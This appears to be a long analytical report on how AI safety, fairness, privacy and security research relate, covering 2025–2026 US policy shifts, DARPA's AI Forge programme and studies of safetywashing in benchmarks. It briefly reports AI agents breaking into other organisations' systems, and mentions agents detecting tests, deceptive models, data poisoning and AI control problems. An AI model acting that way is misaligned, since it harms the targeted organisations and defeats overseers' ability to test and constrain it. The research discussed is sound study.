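Fairness researchers mostly complain that safety researchers leave out their subject, while privacy researchers have seen them adopt part of theirs and change its purpose. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety researchers study how models memorise their training data, but almost only ethics researchers address the collection of data without consent. If a chatbot recites a patient's medical notes, a company can add a filter that stops it. That solves the safety problem, but the notes remain in the model without the patient's consent.

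They also disagree about what counts as protection. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit that holds whatever method an attacker uses, while a safety benchmark shows only that particular attacks failed. The dispute over the word "unlearning" was partly about this difference.

Safety measures can also conflict with privacy. To catch people planning an attack, a company has to monitor its users' conversations, including those about an illness or a divorce. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also cite a proof that training a model to be both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.

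Privacy researchers may have less reason than fairness researchers to feel excluded. Privacy and safety researchers both work on differential privacy, unlearning, and federated learning, which trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place.

### What researchers told interviewers in 2026

Bo and colleagues, based in Canada, studied why researchers in AI safety and ethics so rarely do research on human participants. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mostly through a conference for both fields. The survey covered 32 technical researchers, 26 who study AI's social side, 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy or similar subjects. About 47% worked in North America and 44% in Europe, so the findings aren't specific to American universities.

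Every group wanted more research on people than it was doing. For serious, present risks, the social researchers rated such research 0.74 points more useful on the survey's scale than alternatives such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers also preferred it, but by 0.32 points less. Technical researchers also collaborated across disciplines less than any other group.

Several interviewees thought the two camps had similar goals and were divided more by a lack of contact than by disagreement. One complained that even at the shared conference "the safety groups have money and presence". A doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks and human-level AI planned to make the thesis look like ordinary AI research while slipping in the questions that mattered to the student. Another interviewee suggested rewording human-centred research to make it more attractive to safety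 researchers. Both were considering a kind of relabelling, so robustness groups aren't the only ones tempted by it.

People who attend a joint conference are probably friendlier to the other camp than most, and those who volunteered for interviews were probably already interested in human studies. The researchers who ran the study all do human studies themselves. They grouped participants by discipline, so the results don't show whether fairness and privacy specialists differ. The study is useful for learning what pressures researchers feel, but not how common those pressures are.

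### Four ways of dealing with the other camp

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what researchers publish. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, research labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it discussed the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. A score of 3 or more counted as high, which produced four groups:

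| | Keeps the fields apart | Combines their ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses the other field's positions | Radical confrontation: 32 papers | Critical bridging: 59 papers |
| Ignores them or mentions them in passing | Disengagement: 3,373 papers | Compartmentalised coexistence: 72 papers |

Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side. Ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to do this, for instance by arguing that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they do. In compartmentalised coexistence, one person handles fairness and another alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other. Critical bridging means working on a common problem while being open about disagreements, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want more of it.

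Most of the 95% disengagement figure probably reflects ordinary specialisation. The researchers define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring also includes anyone who had no reason to mention the other field, such as somebody improving an algorithm. The scores are also uncertain, because the researchers' own labels initially agreed only moderately with the model's, with kappas of 0.48 and 0.38. These rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their labels, so the higher figures don't measure independent agreement.

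Safety and fairness research share some technical questions, including how to explain a model, what a benchmark actually measures, and what happens when conditions change. Suppose a diagnostic model is right for 90% of patients in each of two equal-sized groups, but in a new hospital it is right for 90% of one group and 80% of the other. A safety researcher might report that accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and a fairness researcher might report that a 10-point gap opened between the groups. Both need a way to detect the change before it hurts anyone.

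According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, the fields engage with each other mostly in debates about how to describe catastrophic risk and how much priority to give it. Nearly a third of the bridging papers, and of the confrontational ones, address moral questions such as whose values a model should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones addressed robustness or adversarial attacks, compared with about 20% of the disengaged papers. Robustness specialists have therefore contributed very little to this exchange. But they know how to measure filter failures, and could test whether a filter wrongly blocks speakers of African American English as carefully as they test whether an attacker can get past it.

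## What changed when the US government turned from safety to security in 2025?

President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed his own AI order, committing the government to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the text. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan.

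The repeal took little money from universities, because the computing pilot that Biden had ordered kept running and the National Science Foundation's safety grants came from a separate programme. But a professor who had justified robustness research by citing the President's interest in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI now needed another justification, and could cite the new order's mention of national security.

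### Two institutes change their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 and dropped bias and free speech from its work. The institute remained interested in alignment and later set up the Alignment Project.

The US institute's wording changed before its name did. In March, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent a new research agreement to members of the institute's consortium. The old version listed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness among the skills NIST wanted from members. The new one left out all three and asked members to give priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The last two aims come from Trump's January order. Researchers who spoke to Knight anonymously feared that discriminatory algorithms would go unchecked. Nobody lost a grant because of the new wording,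 though, since membership had never come with money.

On 3 June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the heading of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", CIO Dive reported. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the center would stay inside the agency. Its tasks included writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and making voluntary agreements with developers, according to the science policy organisation SSTI.

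Lutnick wanted the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025)). The WMDP benchmark covers the same three subjects. A group that tested chatbots for dangerous virology knowledge could therefore offer the center the same work it would have offered the old institute, but work on the fairness of hiring models no longer fit the center's priorities.

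Commentators disagreed about how much the new name meant. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation", and a month later described the change as a move away from reducing long-term risks and towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was writing for an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, and so had a reason to stress continuity. Both wrote before the center had done much under its new name. The list of risks supports MacKenzie on tests for weapons and cyberattacks, and Carvao on most other subjects.

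### The cancelled grants

On 18 April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) published a statement of its priorities and began to terminate awards that did not fit them, naming in particular work on diversity, equity and inclusion and on misinformation and disinformation. It also said it would not support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to restrict protected speech. By mid-May it had cancelled well over a thousand awards, and its education directorate had lost the most.

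NSF did not name adversarial robustness, interpretability, AI safety or fairness in machine learning among the unwanted subjects, but fairness is closely related to the first unwanted subject. In February the *Washington Post* had reported that NSF staff were searching awards for words including "bias", "inequality" and "women", and a fairness researcher can hardly write a proposal without such words.

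It is unclear how many of the cancelled awards concerned fairness in machine learning. Many were probably about who gets to study science rather than about algorithms, since education projects were affected most. The effect also varied by university. In June a federal judge in California ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore the grants they had cancelled at the University of California, which includes Berkeley and UCLA.

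### What the AI Action Plan kept

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, recommended that DARPA lead a programme with CAISI and NSF to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The plan argued that engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to predict, and that the armed forces can't rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake.

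Someone worried about extinction could have listed the same subjects for other reasons, since the Center for AI Safety or Open Philanthropy had supported interpretability, control and robustness as safety research. But in the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. The plan therefore promised new support for some parts of what NIST called trustworthiness but gave less weight to fairness, another part, although many university groups worked on all of them.

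Trump kept "security" in the title of a later order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June 2026. He directed agencies to protect government systems from attacks that use AI and to work with companies on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack.

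### What AI Forge asks of universities

DARPA and NSF run AI Forge, the programme that the Action Plan recommended, with CAISI. In January 2026 they brought together eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies to choose research problems. Universities are to do the research, but DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) mentions none at the meeting.

The meeting led to 15 problems, five each for interpretability, control and robustness. Most have an older form in the safety or robustness literature:

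| Problem | What DARPA wants | Older form of the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Causal interpretability | Predictions of how a model's internal mechanisms will behave under stress | Circuits |
| Steerable models | A model that stops and asks for guidance when its goals or circumstances change | Badly specified goals, like those of the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* |
| Secure sandboxes | Limits on an AI agent that hold even if its goals differ from its operator's | AI control |
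| Predictive evaluation | Tests that still work on an agent that can tell it is in a test | Research on deceptive models |
| Poisoned training data | Training that limits what a few malicious files can do | Trojans |
| Continual learning | Removal of malicious inputs without retraining the model | Machine unlearning |

DARPA also borrowed the vocabulary of safety researchers. It suggests representation engineering as one way to make models easier to steer. It asks for red-teaming that looks for "deception and goal drift", and for estimates of the risk of rare but catastrophic failures. It blames some failures on "goal misgeneralization", in which behaviour that worked in training goes badly wrong in a new situation. But DARPA presents this as national security research, and "safety" does not appear in the title of the programme, its three areas or any of its 15 problems.

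It is surprising that control now has a third of a federal programme, because hardly any of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted were mainly about it. DARPA defines control more broadly than they did, as building systems that "reliably execute human intent", which is close to the usual meaning of alignment. Even so, DARPA is using a security programme to ask universities for work closer to worries about losing control of AI than most of what the universities had published as safety.

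The military purpose does affect which answers are acceptable. In continual learning, for example, a system goes on learning while it is in use. An enemy could gradually feed it misleading data, and its behaviour could drift away from what its developers tested. Someone mainly concerned about losing control might conclude that a weapon or an intelligence system shouldn't learn this way at all. DARPA's position is that the benefits outweigh the risks, so it is asking researchers how to make continual learning secure, not whether to use it.

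DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information dated 1 June, gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, authorised by its vice president for research or someone of similar rank, and DARPA would not read submissions from individual professors. Universities had to rank the three research areas by interest, state whether they could handle classified work, and accept that the results would be shared, preferably under an open-source licence. The planned projects would last up to a year and cost $750,000 to $3 million or more.

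The rules for the first round of proposals were tighter, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the site through which the programme operates. A university could submit one proposal on one of the problems, with a budget of up to $1.5 million including overheads but not computing costs. The lead researcher had to spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project. Only US citizens and permanent residents could lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers could take part, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, had to file extra paperwork and get approval before the team pitched its idea.

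A large department may have one group that attacks models, another that studies their internals and a third that works on control, but only one of them can apply in each round. DARPA expects a round about every six months. A one-year project also fits awkwardly with a doctorate, which usually takes five years or more. Professors whose students come mostly from abroad have more paperwork than colleagues whose students are American.

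In late August 2026, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. It also listed the first round as closed, and the organisers had not announced dates for the next. DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year. If all 129 institutions applied and ten won, fewer than 8% would succeed.

### The 2026 accord and "super intelligence"

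On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process. No court can enforce the accord, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

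The signatories agreed that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and promised to monitor their models' "alignment". Safety and alignment were thus back in a document Trump had signed, less than sixteen months after his commerce secretary removed "safety" from the institute's name. By then AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems, which made concerns about AI safety harder to dismiss as speculation.

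The press accounts of the accord mention no research funding. Its third part might create some work for academics, because someone has to do the outside evaluations. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, so a company would have to choose the university team that evaluated it.

The only sum announced soon afterwards had a different origin. The Department of War listed AI Forge, at $40 million, among its joint interests with NSF in a release that The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted in October as *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*. AI Forge had been under way for months, and the department presented the money as part of a general plan for American science. It did not say how many years the money would cover. The full $40 million would fund 26 projects at the first round's limit. The federal safety programme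 of 2023 had a planned budget of $20 million over two years.

On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allows. The meaning has not changed so far. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the new term the legal definition of the old one. NSF now claims on its *Super Intelligence* page to have invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s, and the page's link for finding funding "in SI" searches for "artificial intelligence". CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

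This could especially confuse safety researchers, who already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A federal proposal on making super intelligence safe might now be about such a system or about ordinary software such as a spam filter.

Control over the institute was also moving. The administration planned in October to transfer three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites a report by The Information. A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI's risks, so any research money it proposes is unlikely to reach universities before 2027.

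### What did academics do?

The best-documented response is that universities signed up for AI Forge. The 129 institutions include Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Georgia Tech, four of the five American universities that publish the most safety research by ETO's broad count. Neither Stanford, the fifth, nor Princeton was on the list in late August, and GovSignals does not explain why. Joining took little effort, since a university only had to express interest, and administrators did much of the work. The list shows that universities wanted to be eligible for the money, but it doesn't show that their researchers had changed direction.

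The University of Colorado Boulder's internal notice, *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026), asked staff to state which of the three areas their work supported and to describe their past achievements in at most 250 words. A researcher who had published on adversarial images since 2018 could answer by sorting old papers under a new heading. DARPA invited this relabelling because it wanted to know who already had the skills.

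The organisers also looked for people outside the security field. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* appeared on the LessWrong forum, where many readers were worried about catastrophe. They would have found interpretability and control on the list, and those who worked at a university could take part without agreeing with the Department of War about why those subjects matter.

There is much less evidence about the titles of papers, workshops and research centers. The number of safety papers at the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied more than doubled in 2025, but this is a poor test of the policy change because authors submitted papers for most of those conferences by May 2025, before the government renamed the institute and published the Action Plan. The 2026 conferences are the first that could show a general move from "safety" to "security".

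Some academics kept using the word "safety". Researchers funded by NSF's safety programme met in Philadelphia a month after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, and they still called their subject the science of safe AI. Private funders such as Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences also gave researchers little reason to drop the older terms. A professor could write about "contested environments" in a DARPA proposal and "misalignment" in a foundation proposal, and use either term in the paper's introduction.

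Claims that American academics have abandoned "safety" for "security" therefore rest mostly on impressions. The government's own changes are on record. It revoked an order, renamed an institute, cancelled grants and started a new programme. Somebody could check whether researchers followed by comparing the public summaries of NSF awards to the same professors before and after January 2025. If "security" replaced "safety" or "fairness" while the planned experiments stayed the same, the professors changed their wording to suit the funder.

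### Who could adopt the word "security"?

Adversarial machine learning groups hardly had to adopt the security framing, because they had won security grants and published at security conferences before anyone called their research safety. Interpretability experiments usually have no attacker, and AI Forge does not require one. Interpretability groups only have to explain why a military operator, as well as a safety researcher, would want to know what a model is doing.

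Privacy groups could shift some of their work to security. DARPA wants agents that don't leak sensitive data between classification levels, and a group that has studied how chatbots repeat private text could work on that, though it would be protecting the government's secrets. None of the 15 problems covers consent, which matters to groups concerned with people who never agreed to appear in the training data.

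Fairness groups had the most difficulty, because most discrimination involves no attacker. A face recognition system at the gate of a military base might wrongly admit 1 in 1,000 impostors who resemble members of one ethnic group, and 10 in 1,000 who resemble members of another. That is a security flaw, because an intruder would choose to impersonate someone from the second group. The system might also wrongly turn away 1% of the first group's real employees and 5% of the second's. A fairness researcher would consider this error just as important, but a security officer might see it as an inconvenience because nobody is attacking the base. The fairness group could win a security grant to study the first error but would have to leave out the second.

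A fairness group could also frame its work around an attacker, such as someone who poisons a hiring model's training data so that the model rejects women. Computer scientists would accept that as security research, but it would not help with the more common case, in which the model learns from an employer's past decisions to reject women.

The change of vocabulary hurt fairness groups in two ways. They lost the place that "trustworthy" and "responsible" AI had given them in federal documents, and some of the ordinary words for their subject became reasons for NSF to scrutinize a grant more closely. Robustness researchers lost the fashionable word "safety" but went back to "security", an older word that suited them.

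One of those words remained, but with a different meaning. The "ideological bias" in NIST's reported agreement is mainly about politics, and fairness researchers know how to measure it. They often test a chatbot by changing one detail in a question, such as a person's race, and checking whether the answer changes. The same test works for political party.

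## Is the new name opportunistic, and does it blur catastrophic risk?

A researcher who can describe the same project as safety to a foundation and as security to DARPA could be accused of choosing names for convenience. Some people who fear a catastrophe think "safety" now covers so much that it no longer identifies their concern. Others, who doubt that a catastrophe is likely, think that calling ordinary research "safety" makes speculative fears look respectable.

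### Two complaints about one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants separate names for "having AIs not kill everyone" and for making sure banks' AI systems offer fair loans. He told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, similarly said that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

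Broad safety tests do blur the difference between minor and catastrophic harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% mainly or only count passes and failures. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms. On a pass-or-fail test, insulting somebody and helping somebody make a pathogen each count as one failure.

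Albergotti also worried that grouping the risk of biological weapons with arguments about the diversity of AI-generated pictures would make safety a partisan subject. The Trump administration renamed its AI Safety Institute, which fits his prediction, but it went on to fund research on robustness, interpretability and control.

Yudkowsky also guessed, without giving evidence, that bias researchers were broadening the word on purpose to kill efforts to prevent extinction. That doesn't fit how robustness came to be counted as AI safety. Hendrycks did more than most to bring about that change, and he did so because he was worried about extinction.

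Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have the opposite complaint. They think the language of safety helps AI developers evade accountability. Silva and Oduro found that about 1% of safety papers are mainly about catastrophic subjects, and they object that researchers justify the field by citing dangers they rarely study. People who hear that there are thousands of safety papers might conclude that thousands of scientists have found evidence of a threat to humanity, but most of those papers are about jailbreaks, training methods and how models work internally. Nobody appears to have tested whether people make that mistake.

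Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend the broad use of the term in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They argue that tying the field to extinction could exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, and could lead people who reject predictions of extinction to resist safety measures too. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the term had always been broad and that Britain's institute had tried to narrow it. Her history is debatable, since few of the American groups in question used the term before 2022, but the argument about exclusion doesn't depend on it. Kolter, for example, could work on jailbreaks without taking a public position on extinction, and a narrower field might not have included him.

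### What did safety research lose by staying outside universities?

David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Safety researchers kept their distance too. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons they had given him for not publishing at machine learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, they were busy, and nobody wanted to.

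Some also thought there was no time for peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. People who expect human-level AI within a few years have an understandable reason to post their results online instead of waiting.

Transformer argues that because of this speed, ideas got too little outside scrutiny and research gathered around a few topics. It quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They think that people who are already worried about AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, and that a small group of overlapping authors is unlikely to notice. They want stricter evidence because they take the risk seriously. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays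 for much of the research the article criticises, so the criticism comes partly from within.

Peer review alone would not have solved the problem, since conference reviewers had accepted many image defences that robustness researchers soon broke. These researchers routinely attacked one another's published work, and they kept doing so when they moved to language models.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

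Greenwashing is fairly easy to check because someone can measure a company's emissions, but there is no agreed measure of how much a piece of research reduces the risk from AI. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) therefore asked, more narrowly, whether a model's safety score would rise if its developer simply made the model more capable. Hendrycks proposed the study, and most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety.

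They first tested 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and put the results in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component, PC₁. Each model's capability score is its position along that line:

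$$\text{capability}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single score accounted for about 71% of the variation between the chat models. In the paper's examples, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Next they scored the same models on each safety benchmark, turning the scales round where necessary so that higher always meant safer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

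$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of their results for chat models and, in the two image rows, for image classifiers:

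| Supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to naturally confusing photographs | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Supervision of systems that outperform people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoidance of common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Agreement with people's preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resistance to the 2023 automatic jailbreak | HarmBench requests | −28.4% |
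| Absence of bias in ambiguous questions | BBQ (ambiguous) | −37.3% |
| Resistance to small changes in images | Gradient attack on ImageNet | −41.8% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of dangerous biology knowledge | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track general capability. This result is fairly favourable to robustness groups, because better image classifiers do not automatically become more resistant to small image changes, the problem that Mądry's group had formalised in 2017. The benchmarks for "alignment" with people's preferences tracked capability much more closely, although that name sounds more related to the worry about advanced AI.

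The Center had an interest in the outcome because it had helped build WMDP and HarmBench, which both passed. But two of the worst performers, ImageNet-A and ETHICS, were Hendrycks's own work with colleagues including Song and Steinhardt.

WMDP passes because its score has a strong negative correlation with capability, so a developer can't improve it by making the model smarter. This makes WMDP hard to use for safetywashing. But the correlation also means that a model's capability score predicts its WMDP score about as well as it predicts its QuALITY score. Until someone tries to remove the knowledge WMDP tests for, the benchmark adds little information beyond what a general test provides.

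The choice of metric can decide the result, as it did for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds calibration error to how uncertain the model's answers remain. A weak model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25. A strong model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 100% confidence is overconfident but scores 0.05. In language models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had 20.1%.

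The method compares different models, so it is less informative about research that improves one model. A technique that makes a fixed model better calibrated is progress even if its inventor reports Brier scores. Ren and colleagues accept this but say that researchers tend to stop holding the model fixed once a benchmark becomes popular. They also left out interpretability, trojans and anomaly detection, which lacked established benchmarks. Interpretability was the largest category in Silva and Oduro's count, so the result can't be extended to safety research as a whole.

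Ren and colleagues proposed three explanations for safetywashing: work by famous safety researchers gets the safety label by default, companies want to look responsible, and academics frame proposals to please grant-makers. They did not collect data on any of these.

### What later studies found

In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary for the Alignment Forum, the team warned that the correlations could change. TruthfulQA had seemed less tied to capability when models were weaker, and they expected that sycophancy might also become more tied to capability as models improved. A reader objected that correlation ignores how much scores differ between models. If the weakest model scores 70 and the strongest 71, the ranking could match capability perfectly, but the difference would be too small for a company to advertise.

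Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models alike. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. But on refusal tests, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, and neither tendency simply followed capability.

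BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, turned out to work like a reasoning test. It includes questions such as which of a man and a woman who go to the gym together is strong, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model might pick the man, but so might one that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that a BBQ score is often the only bias result companies publish when they release a model. Ren's team had already separated BBQ's ambiguous questions from the unambiguous ones, and scores on the unambiguous ones had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

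Desai's team also found that whether two benchmarks both use a language model as judge predicted their similarity better than whether they claim to measure the same thing. This matters for jailbreak research, which depends on such judges. The team cautions that weak agreement doesn't prove the benchmarks are bad, because something like privacy may have several unrelated parts. The team borrowed its method from the social sciences and included Alexandra Chouldechova, whose 2017 result showed that definitions of fairness conflict. A broad field can attract this kind of outside scrutiny.

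The results for AI agents are less settled. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, which asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Models' headline scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score. By contrast, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

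### Did the questions change, or only the titles?

Even if a benchmark shows that a safety score mostly measures capability, it doesn't explain why researchers used the word "safety." Finding out why requires looking at whether particular researchers changed their questions, whether their concern came before the funding, and whether they dropped the word when it became unwelcome.

Zico Kolter called jailbreaks the same problem as attacks on image classifiers, but the target and most of the experimental work were new. Song had studied attacks for years, but *Representation Engineering*, which she co-wrote, addressed a new question. Steinhardt had worked on both AI safety and robustness by 2018, through *Concrete Problems* and a certified defence, years before chatbots brought the two fields together.

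Funders applied the AI safety label to some researchers' work. Aditi Raghunathan, who worked on the 2018 certified defence, later received $343,235 from Open Philanthropy for research on "adversarial examples". Neither her subject nor its name had changed, but the funder classed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. The Center for AI Safety likewise listed David Wagner's work on Android malware among the projects its computing cluster had supported.

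These researchers are prominent, and someone who changed only the titles of their papers would be less likely to become known for safety work. The evidence therefore can't show how common relabelling is among the hundreds of groups that have published safety papers since 2023.

### Did the concern come before the money?

AI safety funding reached American robustness researchers long before ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers. One was Percy Liang of Stanford, whose project on detecting failures and robustness received $255,160, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016).

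Open Philanthropy followed in 2017 with $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and three graduate students. Before making the grant, it asked him what he wanted to study and why, and he proposed choosing from attacks on machine learning, ways to check that systems work as intended, models that can estimate their own uncertainty, and ways to give models goals in ordinary language. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, he thought the resulting principles were reasonably likely to matter for catastrophic risks, though that would be much harder to evaluate than the research itself.

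A robustness researcher might have chosen these topics anyway, and Liang expected to spend about a fifth of his research time on them. He had also disagreed with the funder about priorities and had once persuaded its programme officer to take a line of research more seriously, which is some evidence that he wasn't simply telling the funder what it wanted to hear. But this account comes from the funder, and he gave his view while applying for money. A year later he was also a member of the NSF-funded Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, which presented similar work as security.

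Around 2021, Open Philanthropy supported a larger group. A typical entry, Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, describes the work "as a means to improve AI safety".

| Researcher | Grant | First support | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry, MIT | $1,430,000 | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Zico Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Probably about 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
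| Dawn Song, Berkeley | $330,000 | Probably about 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia, Southern California | $320,000 | August 2021 | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie, UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 (a later grant) | January 2021 | Open Philanthropy |

The dates for Kolter and Song are inferred from the wording and investigator of their grants, which match those of Mądry's grant. The ICLR 2021 SecML workshop also listed Kolter, Mądry and Raghunathan as speakers, along with Catherine Olsson of Open Philanthropy, who investigated several of these grants.

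These researchers did not need the excitement over chatbots to win safety funding. But it is hard to show from the records that their concern about catastrophic risk came before the money. Song signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Mądry began leading work on catastrophic risk at OpenAI that year, after both had received grants. Open Philanthropy may have picked people who privately shared its worries, contact with it may have persuaded them, or they may have seen the money as support for good robustness research. Steinhardt has the clearest early record of concern, in *Concrete Problems*, but even he was then a student of Liang's, who already had money from the Future of Life Institute.

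### Did they drop the word when the politics changed?

Anyone who had used "safety" only to please the government had a reason to stop in 2025. Some well-known academics kept using it, as did the researchers funded by NSF's safety programme. In September 2026, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, who had worked on *Representation Engineering*, published a paper with Desai and others that referred to "safety benchmarks" throughout. Koyejo acknowledged NSF awards alongside money from OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences.

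The groups gave up little by keeping the word "safety", because private funders still supported work under that name. Dropping the word wouldn't show much about their motives either, since "security" was the older name for robustness research.

The strongest evidence of opportunism would be a researcher who showed no interest in safety before 2022, began calling their existing experiments "safety" research when funding for it arrived, and switched the label to "security" in 2025 while still running the same experiments. No named American robustness researcher has been publicly documented doing all three, but nobody appears to have searched systematically.
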